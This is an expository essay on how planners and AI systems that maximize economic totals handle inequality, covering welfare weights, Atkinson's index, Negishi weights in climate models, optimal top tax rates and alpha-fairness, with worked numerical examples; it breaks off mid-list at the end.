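# How AI systems that optimize economic totals treat inequality

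## Three ways inequality can matter to a system that maximizes a total

Many systems that set taxes or hand out resources are designed to maximize an aggregate objective, which is a single total over people, such as a country's output, a platform's revenue, or the health that a hospital gets out of a fixed budget. Chen and Hooker (2020), who work on problems such as healthcare allocation and disaster preparation, write in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* that optimization models generally do this, even though many practical decisions also involve a trade-off with fairness. A plain total doesn't show how much each person gets. Whether inequality affects what the system does therefore depends on what else the designers put into the objective, what limits they place on it, and whether people produce less when they get less.

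### Planners and what they maximize

Economists call whoever or whatever sets the taxes or the allocation the planner. In theory, the planner is imaginary. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), the planner chooses, for every period into the future, how much each type of worker consumes and works and how much capital and AI the economy holds. The planner cannot spend more than the economy produces, and cannot pick an allocation in which one type of worker would do better by passing as the other.

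The planner can also be software. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) put a neural network in charge of income tax in a small simulated economy. The network and the simulated workers learn by reinforcement learning, which means using trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used the same method to train a planner to maximize players' total return, and tested it with human participants.

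To rank policies, a planner needs a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's outcomes into one number. The simplest rule adds the outcomes. Other rules apply a curve to each outcome before adding, so that an extra unit counts for less when it goes to someone who already has a lot. In a two-person example from Liang and Lu's *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* (2024), outcomes of 2 and 2 have the same sum as outcomes of 1 and 3, but adding square roots gives the equal pair 2.83 and the unequal pair 2.73. Inequality aversion is how fast the value of an extra unit falls as the person receiving it gets richer. With zero aversion, the rule is the plain sum. As aversion grows without limit, only the worst-off person counts, a position that economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls.

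A welfare weight is how much one more unit for a particular person adds to the planner's objective. In a plain sum, everybody's weight is 1. Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, start from the weights instead of deriving them from an overall objective. To judge a small tax reform that leaves the budget unchanged, they multiply each person's gain or loss in dollars by that person's weight and add up the results. The reform is desirable if the total is positive. This lets the weights reflect things other than income or satisfaction. For instance, society might put more weight on people from disadvantaged backgrounds because they worked harder for the same earnings. However, the method can judge only small changes to the current system, so it cannot rank two very different tax systems when no small reform would improve either.

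Unlike any of these three, the Gini coefficient is a measure of inequality, and the most common one. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and near 1 when one person in a large population has everything. It equals half the average gap between two people drawn at random (the same person may be drawn twice), divided by the average holding. With only two people, it cannot exceed 0.5. Among the rich countries of the OECD, the coefficient after taxes and transfers ranged from about 0.25 in Denmark to 0.48 in Mexico in 2008–2009.

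### Ten machine-hours

A hypothetical case shows how much an allocation can depend on the objective. A planner has ten machine-hours to divide between two people, A and B. A produces 3 units of output per machine-hour, B produces 1, and each keeps what they produce.

If the planner maximizes the sum, it gives A all ten hours, because each hour adds more to the sum when it goes to A. A ends with 30 units, and B ends with none.

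Suppose instead that the planner maximizes the sum of logarithms. A logarithm rises more slowly as its input grows, and a person's welfare weight is 1 divided by what they have. The best division is five hours each, which gives A 15 units and B 5. At that point, another hour would bring A 3 units with a weight of 1/15, or B 1 unit with a weight of 1/5. Both come to 1/5, so moving an hour either way gains nothing. A still has three times as much as B, and the planner accepts this inequality because A's hours produce three times as much.

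The system could instead maximize the plain sum while ensuring that B ends with at least 3 units. B then gets three hours and A gets the other seven, so A ends with 21 units and B with 3. This requirement lowers the total from 30 units to 24. Researchers call the share lost, here one fifth, the price of fairness.

Finally, suppose there is no longer a floor, but A's output halves whenever B gets less than 4 units, perhaps because B maintains the machine. Giving everything to A now yields only 15. Giving B four hours yields 18 for A and 4 for B, a total of 22. No other division does better, so a planner that maximizes only the sum will choose this one.

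| What the planner does | A | B | Total | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the sum | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Maximizes the sum of logarithms | 15 | 5 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Maximizes the sum, with a floor of 3 for B | 21 | 3 | 24 | 0.38 |
| Maximizes the sum, when A's output depends on B | 18 | 4 | 22 | 0.32 |

In the top row, inequality is no longer part of the problem. In each of the other rows, B gets something, each time for a different reason.

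### Inequality as an end

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2002) separates people who value equality for its own sake from people who value it as a means to something else. For a planner, equality is an end when the objective depends directly on the distribution. The test is whether the planner would still give up output for equality if equality had no effect on output. The planner that adds logarithms would, since it gives up 10 of 30 units for B's sake even though B's share is of no use to A in its version of the example.

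Researchers have built planners like this. One of the two objectives Zheng and colleagues used was equality multiplied by productivity. In an earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), the trained planner raised equality by 47% over an untaxed market, while productivity fell by 11%.

One can measure how strongly such a planner favors equality by finding the equal division that it would rate exactly as highly as the unequal one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* traces this method to the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm, Anthony Atkinson and Amartya Sen. If two people have 15 and 5, and the planner adds up the logarithms of these amounts, the equal division is about 8.7 each, so the planner would accept a drop in the total from 20 to 17.3, or 13%, in exchange for full equality.

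The word "end" needs qualifying here. If the logarithm describes how much satisfaction A and B get from their output, and the planner simply adds up satisfaction, then the planner has no objection to unequal satisfaction. It spreads output around because a unit adds more satisfaction where there is less output, which the same encyclopedia entry treats as an empirical fact about people rather than a principled aversion to inequality. Followers of the philosopher Derek Parfit would add that a planner can favor the badly off because they are badly off, regardless of how they compare with anyone else. A sum of logarithms fits that view as well. The test above cannot distinguish these readings because it covers only output. On all of them, though, the planner will give up some total output for a more equal division even when equality does not raise output, and this is the behavior that matters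 for a tax or an allocation.

### Inequality as a side constraint

A side constraint is a limit on permitted distributions that the planner must respect while it maximizes something else. The term comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives the standard example that one person may not kill another even when that is the only way to prevent three other killings. Someone whose goal was to minimize killings would kill the one person. A guaranteed minimum for B uses the same form of argument but doesn't share Nozick's politics, since he used the idea to oppose redistribution.

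The test is whether the planner does anything more for equality once it has met the limit. If B receives 3 units from an outside source, the floor is already met, so the planner with the floor gives all ten hours to A. A ends with 30 units and B with 3. The planner that adds logarithms still gives B three and a half hours, so A ends with 19.5 units and B with 6.5.

Computer scientists often write fairness into algorithms in this form, as a parity constraint, which requires that some statistic, such as the approval rate, be equal across groups. Liang and Lu prove that a parity constraint is not just a blunt way of expressing concern for the worse-off group. In their example, an algorithm decides whom to treat based only on which of two equally large groups a patient belongs to. In one group 80% of people need treatment, and in the other 20% do. A designer who wants each group to get as many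 correct decisions as possible treats everyone in the needier group and nobody in the other, which is the correct decision for 80% of the people in each. The parity constraint known as equalized odds requires equal treatment rates among people with the same need. Since the algorithm has no information about individual need, it has to treat both groups at the same rate, and average accuracy falls to 50%.

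The two designers sometimes agree. If need were equally common in both groups, and most people had it, treating everyone would satisfy both. But the proof shows that for any common type of parity constraint and any welfare function of the kind it covers, there is some population for which the two lead to different decisions. Liang and Lu also describe both approaches as an objective minus a penalty for unfairness. With a side constraint, the penalty is zero up to the limit and infinite past it, while the penalty grows gradually when equality is an end.

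*Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) argues for the gradual version. One of its reasons is that maximizing welfare tends to promote equity across all groups, so nobody has to decide in advance which ones deserve protection. That is true of some welfare functions but not of the plain sum, which left B with nothing.

### Inequality as an instrument

In the last row of the table, the planner gives B 4 units only because doing so raises the total. Equality produced for this reason is instrumental equality. Equality can also affect the total outside this example. Zheng and colleagues note that large gaps reduce people's economic opportunity and damage their health. In the game that Koster and colleagues studied, players can keep the resources they receive or return them with interest, so a planner that maximizes the total has reason to consider who gets what, but only to the extent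 that it changes how much players return.

This kind of protection lasts only as long as it raises the total. If A's output no longer depends on B, the planner goes back to 30 and 0. The same can happen if the link only weakens. If neglecting B cut A's output by a fifth instead of a half, giving everything to A would yield 24 units, which is more than 22, so the planner would give B nothing even though neglecting B would still reduce A's output.

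### Telling the roles apart

The allocation alone doesn't show which role inequality plays. Under the same rule, where A's output halves when B gets less than 4, three different planners all choose 18 for A and 4 for B. One maximizes the sum. Another maximizes the sum with a floor of 4 for B. The third has an inequality aversion of about 0.73, on a scale where 0 is the plain sum and 1 is the sum of logarithms. An observer who saw only the allocation might credit any of them with a concern for B.

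An observer can tell the three planners apart only by changing the situation. If the halving rule is repealed, the planner that maximizes the sum immediately stops giving B any hours, while the other two don't change their allocations. If B then receives 4 units from outside, the planner with the floor gives all its hours to A, while the inequality-averse planner still gives B a little over an hour and a half.

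Such changes are easy to make on paper but much harder elsewhere, and some kinds of evidence allow them far more than others. A mathematical proof can establish what an objective implies in every case that meets the proof's assumptions, but other methods are needed to show whether any working system has that objective. In a simulated economy, researchers can rewrite the objective, retrain the planner and watch the simulated workers adjust. Their findings apply to the simulation, and Zheng and colleagues state plainly that their conclusions are not meant for any specific real economy. Experiments that replace the simulated workers with people can establish how participants respond to a planner, at least within the rules and length of a game.

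Trials that gave aid to some people and withheld it from others yield treatment effects, the differences a program makes to people's outcomes. From these a researcher can work out whom each objective would select, and whether the poorest people are also those who would gain most, even if no planner ever acted on the answer. Deployed systems show who was harmed in practice. They rarely show why, because designers often maximize a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quantity they care about, and a bad proxy can do the same harm as an objective that ignores distribution. Language models are in one respect the easiest to test, because a researcher can reword a case as often as needed and run both changes in an afternoon. The answers show how a model divides resources in a written case, but it may act differently with a real budget.

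## When welfare economics lets distribution drop out

Economists have several ways of judging a policy by its total alone. The simplest is to add up everyone's gains and losses in dollars. In a standard model of income tax, a planner that does this will not redistribute at all.

### The best tax rate when every dollar counts the same

Suppose a government taxes all earnings at a single rate t and pays the revenue back in equal shares. Assume that each person's utility, a number that stands for how well off they are, equals their consumption minus the cost of their effort, both in dollars. An extra dollar then adds one unit of utility, whether the person is rich or poor. The government adds up everyone's utility with equal weights.

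Each person consumes what they earn, minus tax, plus a share of the revenue. Over the whole population, the taxes and the rebates are the same money, so they cancel, which leaves:

sum of utilities = total earnings − total effort cost

The tax rate doesn't appear here, so it can change the total only by changing how much people work. Someone who keeps 1 − t of each extra dollar works until the effort of earning another dollar outweighs the 1 − t they would keep. But that dollar would add a full dollar to the total, since the tax is rebated to somebody, so at any positive rate people stop working too soon. Under a subsidy they work too much, putting in more than a dollar's worth of effort to earn a dollar, so the best rate is zero.

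For example, suppose earning z requires effort of z²/60 from A and z²/20 from B. Without a tax, A earns 30 and B earns 10, which leaves A with 15 and B with 5 after subtracting effort, a total of 20. With a 20% tax, A earns 24 and B earns 8, and each gets a rebate of 3.2. This leaves A with 12.8 and B with 6.4 after subtracting effort. The gap narrows from 10 to 6.4, but the total drops to 19.2, so the planner rejects the tax.

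If the tax didn't change what A and B earned, the total would be 20 at every rate, and the planner would have no reason to prefer one rate to another. Saez and Stantcheva point out that, with fixed earnings, there is no case for taxing anyone if utility rises in a straight line with income, but there is a case for making all incomes equal if each extra dollar adds even slightly less utility than the one before. The result therefore depends largely on the assumption that an extra dollar adds as much to a rich person's utility as to a poor person's.

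### Winners who could compensate the losers

Few economists around 1900 would have accepted that assumption. Many favored redistribution because they thought extra income was more useful to the poor, as Stanton (2010) recounts in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*. In 1932 Lionel Robbins objected that nobody can observe other people's satisfaction, so nobody can show that a dollar does more for one person than for another. If he was right, economists could no longer add up utilities and needed another way to judge a policy that helps some people and hurts others.

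Nicholas Kaldor proposed a test for economic improvement in 1939, in a reply to Roy Harrod. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Harrod had argued that the community's gain from Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws outweighed the landlords' loss only if one treated everybody as equal in some sense. Kaldor replied that this comparison was unnecessary, because a change is an improvement if the winners could more than compensate the losers. John Hicks developed the same idea, and economists now call it the Kaldor-Hicks test.

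Abolishing the 20% tax passes this test. A gains 2.2 and B loses 1.4, so A could pay B 1.4 and still be ahead by 0.8. The test doesn't require A to pay, only that the gains and losses in money add up to more than zero, which is how the planner in the tax example decides. Stanton objects that economists who refuse to add up utility still compare people implicitly when they add up income, because they treat a dollar as equal for everyone.

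Amartya Sen, whom Stanton quotes, called compensation tests "either redundant or unconvincing." If the winners do compensate the losers, nobody has lost and no test is needed. If they don't, the losers are worse off, and it doesn't help them that the winners could have paid. Hicks had defended the tests in 1941 by arguing that if a society adopts every change that passes, most people will probably be better off over time, because the losers from one change will be winners from others. That is plausible when losses fall more or less at random, but much less so when the same people keep losing, and a planner that measures value in money can easily produce that pattern.

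Economists usually measure value in money by willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get something. A market's surplus is the buyers' willingness to pay minus the sellers' costs. Suppose A has an income of 30 and B has 10, and losing a tenth of their income would hurt them equally. If a medical appointment would do each of them just enough good to make up for that loss, A will pay up to 3 for it and B up to 1. Even if the appointment did B twice as much good, B would pay only 1.9. A planner that maximizes the sum of willingness to pay will give A both this appointment and the next one.

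The test can also contradict itself. Tibor Scitovsky showed that a move from one allocation to another can pass, and then the move back can pass too. This can't happen in the tax example, where a dollar has the same value for everyone.

### Negishi weights in climate models

Climate economists use utility functions that flatten out as income rises, and some have had to work to keep distribution out of their models. They use integrated assessment models, which join a model of the economy to a model of the climate, to calculate how far to cut emissions. Many of these models divide the world into regions and maximize a sum of regional utilities. Since an extra dollar adds more utility in a poor region, the way to maximize that sum in an unrestricted model is to move income from rich regions to poor ones until incomes are equal. Modelers who wanted advice about carbon saw this as a problem.

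Their solution came from Takashi Negishi, who proved in 1960 that the outcome of a competitive market can be found by maximizing a weighted sum of utilities. Each person's weight must be inversely proportional to their marginal utility, the utility that one more dollar would bring them. According to Stanton, climate modelers first run the model without weights and without any trade or transfers between regions. They then calculate the marginal utility of consumption for each region and period, and run the model again with the reciprocals as fixed weights.

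If utility is the logarithm of consumption, a region that consumes 30 per person has a marginal utility of 1/30 and gets a Negishi weight of 30, while a region that consumes 10 gets a weight of 10. These weights multiply utility, so an extra dollar adds 1 to the objective in either region. Every region therefore has the same welfare weight per dollar, and no transfer can raise the total. The existing distribution is optimal by construction. If the two regions had consumed 39 and 1, their weights would have been 39 and 1, and that distribution would have been optimal too.

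Stanton's main complaint is that the modelers are inconsistent. They assume that people will be richer in the future, so they give a future dollar less weight, which makes paying now to prevent later damage look less worthwhile. With logarithmic utility and growth of 2% a year, consumption triples in about 55 years, and a dollar then counts for a third of a dollar today, even before the modeler adds any preference for the present. Yet the modelers give a dollar the same weight in two regions today, even when one is three times as rich as the other.

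Giving equal weight to everyone's utility could in theory raise or lower the best carbon price, because poor regions suffer more from warming but are also hurt more by each dollar spent on cutting emissions. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang 2025) measured the effect with RICE, a regional climate model associated with the economist William Nordhaus. Lang replaced the Negishi weights with equal weights but kept a single world carbon price and ruled out transfers, so that the two versions differed only in how they treated inequality. With equal weights, the best carbon price for 2025 was about 15% higher. Most of the difference came from Africa, which has the highest damages and the fastest population growth in the model. The best price for Africa alone is more than twice the best price for the United States. Lang also shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, Negishi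 weights work like "one dollar, one vote" among regions, while equal weights work roughly like "one person, one vote."

Nordhaus's defense, as quoted by Lang, is that if the starting distribution is ethically unacceptable, the maximization is "purely algorithmic" and has no compelling ethical force. On this view, the model simulates what markets would do if polluters had to pay for the damage, and recommends nothing. This is a fair answer for someone who reads the output as a forecast. But the models' output includes a course of action labeled "optimal," and Stanton thinks most of the officials and campaigners who use the results have probably never heard of the weights.

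Negishi weights are not the only way to separate climate policy from the wider question of world poverty. In *Coase Meets Negishi*, Lang, Kotchen and Gordon (2026) show that different weights follow from different views about who owns the atmosphere, ranging from a right to pollute to a right to be free of pollution. Climate change and climate policy both create winners and losers, so a modeler who sets aside existing inequality still has to decide who should bear the new losses.

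### The case for leaving distribution to taxes

Some economists defend maximizing a total by arguing that another part of government can take care of distribution. The idea goes back to the second welfare theorem, which states that, with perfect markets, a government can reach any Pareto efficient outcome by first making lump-sum transfers and then letting people trade freely. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. A lump-sum transfer doesn't depend on anything the person can change, so it doesn't discourage work. A government that could make such transfers could settle separately how large the total is and who gets what.

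No government has it, because taxes depend on what people earn, and people can choose to earn less. A more practical form of the argument takes this into account. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser made it for public programs in 1979, and Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made it for legal rules in 1994.

Suppose people who cause accidents must pay higher damages the more they earn, so that each extra dollar of earnings costs them one cent in expected damages. This rule discourages work as much as a tax increase of one percentage point would. Unlike the tax, it also makes high earners too cautious and low earners too careless. The government could instead set damages equal to the harm done and raise the income tax by one percentage point. People would have the same incentive to work, about as much money would go from rich to poor, and everyone would take the right amount of care. The resulting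 surplus could in principle be shared among everyone. By the same reasoning, a planner that allocates loans or hospital appointments should maximize the total benefit and ignore who is poor.

The argument depends on several assumptions. The rule must redistribute according to income, because an income tax can't copy a rule that helps people whose disadvantage doesn't show in their earnings, such as people in poor health. The program must not itself affect how willing people are to work, as subsidized childcare does. Money must be able to make up for whatever the program withholds. Above all, the government must actually change the tax.

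If no transfer follows, the losers go uncompensated, as they can under the Kaldor-Hicks test. Lang quotes Sen's remark that the practical relevance of the second welfare theorem is "severely limited" without a political mechanism to redistribute resources. There is no world government to send rich countries' money to the countries that a climate policy hurts. Lang adds that one can't settle the size of the emissions cut before the distribution, because what people will pay for a stable climate depends on how rich they are.

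For such cases, Lang recommends choosing the objective on ethical grounds and then treating the lack of transfers as a limit on what the planner can do. The planner then accounts for inequality in the policy itself. With logarithmic utility, losing a dollar reduces utility three times as much in a region that consumes 10 per person as in one that consumes 30. Cutting emissions therefore reduces total utility least when the carbon price is three times as high in the rich region. In Lang's simulations, letting prices differ this way reduced total emissions by 21% compared with the Negishi version, because rich regions cut more than the poorest regions added. Different prices could push polluting industries toward the low-price regions, although Lang thinks border charges and binding emission targets could prevent this.

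A defender of the tax argument can still argue that a planner who gives up some of the total in every program to reduce inequality loses more than they would by redistributing through taxes. This argument is strong when a government controls both the programs and the taxes, but much weaker when a company or a hospital controls a single allocation and has no say over taxes.

### How distribution returns

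Distribution affects the total again once an extra dollar counts for less when it goes to someone who has more. In the tax example, A ends up with 15 and B with 5 when there is no tax. If the planner adds up the logarithms of what A and B end up with, the best tax rate rises from zero to about 15.5%. A then has 13.3 and B has 6.2, so the total falls from 20 to 19.5. If the planner cares only about B, the best rate is one third, which gives B 6.7 and A 11.1. A higher rate would leave B with less, because A and B would earn so much less that the rebate would not make up for the higher tax.

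Saez and Stantcheva give a formula that covers all three planners:

t = (1 − ḡ) / (1 − ḡ + e)

Here e is the elasticity of earnings, the percentage by which total earnings rise when the share that people keep rises by 1%. In the example, it is 1. ḡ is the average of people's welfare weights, with each person counted in proportion to their earnings. The weights are scaled so that their plain average is 1. If everyone has the same weight, ḡ is 1 and the tax rate is zero, however little people respond to taxes. If only B counts, B's weight is 2 and A's is 0. Since B earns a quarter of total earnings, ḡ is 0.5 and the tax rate is one third.

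The result therefore depends on how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. Anthony Atkinson's measure of inequality, published in 1970, makes this rate an explicit choice through a parameter for inequality aversion, ε. The measure uses the equal income, which is the amount that, if everyone received it, a planner would rate as highly as the actual incomes. To calculate it, one raises each income to the power 1 − ε, takes the average, and raises the result to the power 1/(1 − ε). When ε is 1, this formula is undefined, and the geometric mean is used instead. The Atkinson index is the percentage by which the equal income falls short of the average income. The table shows the results for two people with incomes of 10 and 30.

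| Inequality aversion | Equal income judged as good | Atkinson index | Dollars the planner would take from the richer person to give the poorer one a dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 18.7 | 7% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 17.3 | 13% | 3 |
| 2 | 15 | 25% | 9 |
| Rising without limit | 10 | 50% | Any number |

The last column applies to small transfers. At an aversion of 1, a transfer is worth making even if almost two thirds of the money disappears on the way. At an aversion of 2, almost eight ninths can disappear.

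Evidence alone can't settle which row is right. If the curve describes how satisfaction depends on income, researchers could hope to measure it, but Stanton notes that there is no standard value for how quickly utility flattens as income rises, because conventional theory holds that utility can't be measured. Many climate models use the logarithm, a choice Stanton calls arbitrary. If the curve instead describes how much society cares about the poor, it is an ethical judgment.

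### People who convert income poorly

A flattening utility curve favors the poor only when the same curve applies to everyone. Sen pointed out in the 1970s that when people's curves differ, maximizing total utility can give less income to someone who is already at a disadvantage. Suppose A and B have 30 units of income to share, A's utility is the square root of A's income, and B, who has a disability, gets half as much utility as A from the same income. The sum of their utilities is highest when A gets 24 units and B gets 6.

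Saez and Stantcheva raise the same problem in tax theory, where a utilitarian planner gives more to people who are better able to enjoy consumption. They think society would be reluctant to do this, and their survey supports them. People do accept giving more to someone with an objective need, such as high medical bills. Maximizing the sum of utility rightly gives that person more, because the bills make an extra dollar more useful, but it wrongly gives less to someone whose disability makes an extra dollar less useful.

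A planner could ignore the difference, use one curve for everybody, and give A and B 15 each, but B would still have half of A's utility. Prioritarians, as philosophers call people who share Parfit's view, apply a second curve, this time to utility, so that a gain in utility counts for more when it goes to someone with little of it. How much this helps B depends on how steeply the value of extra utility falls as utility rises. With an aversion of 1, applied to utility instead of income, the best division is again 15 each. Below 1, B still gets less than A. At 2, B gets 18.4 and A gets 11.6. As the aversion grows without limit, B's share approaches 24 and A's approaches 6, the division that gives them equal utility.

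So a mild priority for the badly off doesn't answer Sen's objection. A strong one does, but at the limit it lowers total utility from 6.1 to 4.9, and it would give B most of the income even if B could barely benefit from it. The planner also has to know who converts income into utility poorly, which brings back Robbins's doubt about comparing people's satisfaction. Sen concluded that we should look at what people are able to do and be, such as getting around or taking part in their community. A planner that observes only income or revenue doesn't have that information either.

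### The tax rate on top earners

Governments know even less about people than these examples assume. James Mirrlees built this limit into tax theory in 1971. In his model, people differ in skill, meaning the wage they can command. The government would like to tax skill, but it can see only earnings, and a skilled person can earn less and pass for someone less skilled. Mirrlees asked which tax schedule maximizes a social welfare function when the government has to balance its budget and people choose how much to work. The planner in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* faces the same limit on what it can observe.

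The model yielded few general lessons for policy. The most famous, which other economists derived a few years later, is that the tax on the last dollar earned by the highest earner should be zero. Nobody earns more, so a tax on further earnings would raise nothing and would only discourage that person. This result has almost no bearing on how to tax rich people in general. In 2007 the 400 Americans with the highest incomes all had more than $138.8 million, and their average was $344.8 million, so there was still a great deal of income to tax above that threshold.

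In 2001 Saez rewrote Mirrlees's results in terms of quantities that economists can estimate. For the top tax bracket, the best rate is

τ = (1 − g) / (1 − g + ae)

where

- τ is the tax rate on each extra dollar earned above the threshold of the top bracket.
- g is the welfare weight of top earners, or the value to the planner of one more dollar in their hands compared with a dollar of government revenue.
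- a describes how thin the top of the income distribution is. It equals the average income of people above the threshold, divided by the amount by which that average exceeds the threshold. In the United States in 2007, the threshold for the top 1% was about $400,000 and their average income was about $1.2 million, so a was 1.5.
- e is the elasticity of top earners' reported income, the percentage by which it rises when the share they keep rises by 1%.

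To see where the formula comes from, suppose the government raises the top rate by one percentage point. The average top earner has $800,000 above the threshold and would pay $8,000 more if nothing else changed. But people respond by reporting less income. Suppose the elasticity is 0.25, a mid-range estimate, and the starting rate is 42.5%, about the combined American top rate around 2010. The average top earner then reports about $5,200 less, which costs the government about $2,200 in tax. The government still gains $5,800, so a planner that gives top earners no weight keeps raising the rate. The loss grows as the rate rises, and at about 73% it reaches $8,000 and cancels the gain.

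If g is 0.5, the planner counts the $8,000 that the top earner pays as a loss worth $4,000, so only $4,000 remains to set against the lost revenue. The best rate is then 57%. If g is 1, the planner values a dollar taken from a top earner as much as the dollar it raises, so nothing remains to set against the lost revenue and the best rate is zero. This is the planner from the start of the section. All three planners make the same assumptions about the economy, with a at 1.5 and e at 0.25. They differ only in their choice of g, and tax data can't show which choice is right.

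Logarithmic utility puts g close to zero. In 2007 the average income of the top 1% was about 26 times that of the median family, so an extra dollar was worth about 4% as much to them. Setting g to 0.04 lowers the best rate by only about one percentage point. A planner using any ordinary utility curve that flattens as income rises will therefore choose a high top rate, unless top earners respond strongly to taxes. Estimates of that response vary. When g is zero, an elasticity of 0.57 gives a rate of 54%, and an elasticity of 0.17 gives 80%. Much of the response is avoidance, such as shifting income to another year, which a government can reduce by closing loopholes. The simple formula also leaves out people who gain from a top earner's work without paying for it. If high taxes discourage inventors whose ideas raise everyone's income, the best rate is lower.

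The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer g from a tax rate. With the same a and e, a top rate of 42.5% is optimal only if g is about 0.72. Researchers have inferred welfare weights from real aid programs in a similar way. Saez's formulas have also become a standard of comparison for simulated tax planners, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reviews several of these planners.

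### Weights that don't come from utility

A planner chooses Saez and Stantcheva's generalized weights directly, and can use them to express views about fairness that no sum of utilities contains. For example, many people would object to taking all of someone's income and sharing it out, even if nobody worked less as a result. To reflect this, a planner can give more weight to people who pay more tax. If earnings are fixed, the best tax is zero when the weights depend only on taxes paid, as libertarians would want, and it equalizes all incomes when the weights depend only on disposable income. If the weights fall with disposable income and rise just as strongly with taxes paid, the best tax is a flat 50%.

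A planner might therefore choose a tax of zero either because they think a dollar is worth the same to everyone or because they think people are entitled to what they earn.

Generalized weights can also depend on why a person is poor. A utilitarian sum gives the same weight to a person who can't work and a person who would work if benefits were lower, as long as they consume the same amount. Saez and Stantcheva show that if society gives no weight to people who would work if benefits were lower, benefits and taxes both fall. If everyone out of work were in that group, the best benefit would be zero. A utilitarian planner also has reason to tax taller people more heavily than shorter people with the same income, because taller people earn more on average. Suitable generalized weights can rule this out unless taller people also gain from it.

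This freedom can lead to contradictions. *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* (2021) questions whether it makes sense to judge small reforms without an overall objective. A long series of small reforms can turn one tax system into a very different one, so approving each step amounts to ranking the final system above the first. Unless the weights have the same structure as a utilitarian sum, these rankings can contradict each other, and a planner that adopted every reform its weights favored could return to the tax system it started with.

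This is a practical problem for anyone who wants to automate the planner, because a system trained by reinforcement learning needs a number to maximize. Saez and Stantcheva prove that, as long as no weight is negative, some ordinary weighted sum of utilities always satisfies the same conditions at the tax system their method selects. But the weights in that sum depend on the solution, so in practice a designer can't write them down before finding it.

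## What the mathematics of fair allocation shows

A designer who wants to replace a limit with a weight faces a similar difficulty. A planner that maximizes a total within a limit makes the same choice it would make if it instead gave the right amount of extra weight to the people the limit protects. But the designer usually has to solve the problem to learn how large that weight is.

### How a floor turns into a weight

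In the machine-hours example, A makes 3 units an hour, B makes 1, and the planner must leave B with at least 3 units. Raising this minimum by one unit means moving one more hour to B. A loses 3 units and B gains 1, so the total falls by 2. This loss in the objective per unit of tightening is the constraint's multiplier, which economists also call a shadow price.

To turn the multiplier into a weight, drop the floor and instead add 2 to the objective for every unit that B has above 3:

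A's output + B's output + 2 × (B's output − 3) = A's output + 3 × B's output − 6

The 6 is the same for every division, so it doesn't affect the choice. The floor is therefore equivalent to counting each unit of B's output three times. With this weight, an hour is worth 3 to the planner whoever gets it, so every division is equally good, including the one that gives B three hours.

The two planners behave very differently once A's productivity changes.

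| A's output per hour | Planner with a floor of 3 for B | Planner that counts B's output three times | Weight on B that matches the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A gets 14, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 10 | 2 |
| 3 | A gets 21, B gets 3 | Any division | 3 |
| 5 | A gets 35, B gets 3 | A gets 50, B gets 0 | 5 |

If a better machine lets A make 5 units an hour, an hour is worth 5 with A and 3 with B, so the planner with the fixed weight gives B nothing. The floor still guarantees B 3 units, even when that greatly reduces the total. If A could make 100 units an hour, giving B those 3 units would reduce the total by 297. A floor makes more sense if B needs 3 units to survive, and a weight makes more sense if the designer knows how much output they would give up to help B but not how much helping B will take.

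Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, study classifiers, which are programs that sort people into classes such as "approve" and "reject." They prove that any set of decisions a classifier makes is optimal under some set of welfare weights. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to what they would gain from the resource, the same formula as for Negishi weights.

Every allocation maximizes welfare under some set of weights, so doing so doesn't justify an allocation. But critics can calculate those weights and ask whether anyone would openly defend them. The same question applies to a planner that maximizes the plain sum, because equal weights are also a choice, as *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) points out.

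### Alpha-fairness

A designer who doesn't want to fix a weight in advance can use alpha-fairness, which ranks allocations in the same way as Atkinson's equal income, with α in place of ε. For outcomes u₁ to uₙ, the planner maximizes

(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / (1 − α)

where α is zero or more. When α is 1, the planner adds up logarithms instead, which is the same as maximizing Nash welfare, the product of everyone's outcomes. John Nash derived this rule in 1950 from conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet. Engineers, who use it to share out network capacity, call it proportional fairness. At α = 0 the rule is the plain sum, and the limit in which only the worst-off person counts is called maximin. A person with outcome u has a welfare weight of u^(−α).

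In the machine-hours example, A ends up with 3^(1/α) times as much as B.

| α | Rule | A | B | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plain sum | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0% |
| 1 | Nash welfare | 15 | 5 | 20 | 33% |
| 2 | | 11.0 | 6.3 | 17.3 | 42% |
| Rising without limit | Maximin | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 50% |

Alpha also determines whether B gains or loses when A becomes more productive. If A's output again rises from 3 to 5 units an hour, a planner with an α of 0.5 cuts B's time from 2.5 hours to 1.7, while one with an α of 2 raises it from 6.3 hours to 6.9. An hour with A now yields more, which is a reason to give A more time, but A is also richer, which lowers A's weight. At α = 1 these effects cancel out, and A and B get five hours each however productive either of them is.

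### How high the price of fairness can go

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness* (2011), worked out the worst case for Nash welfare and maximin. They assume that the possible outcomes form a convex set, meaning that if two outcomes are possible, so is any mixture of them. In the simplest version they also assume that everyone has the same maximum, which is what a person would get if the planner cared about nobody else. With n people, the price of fairness is then at most

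- 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for Nash welfare
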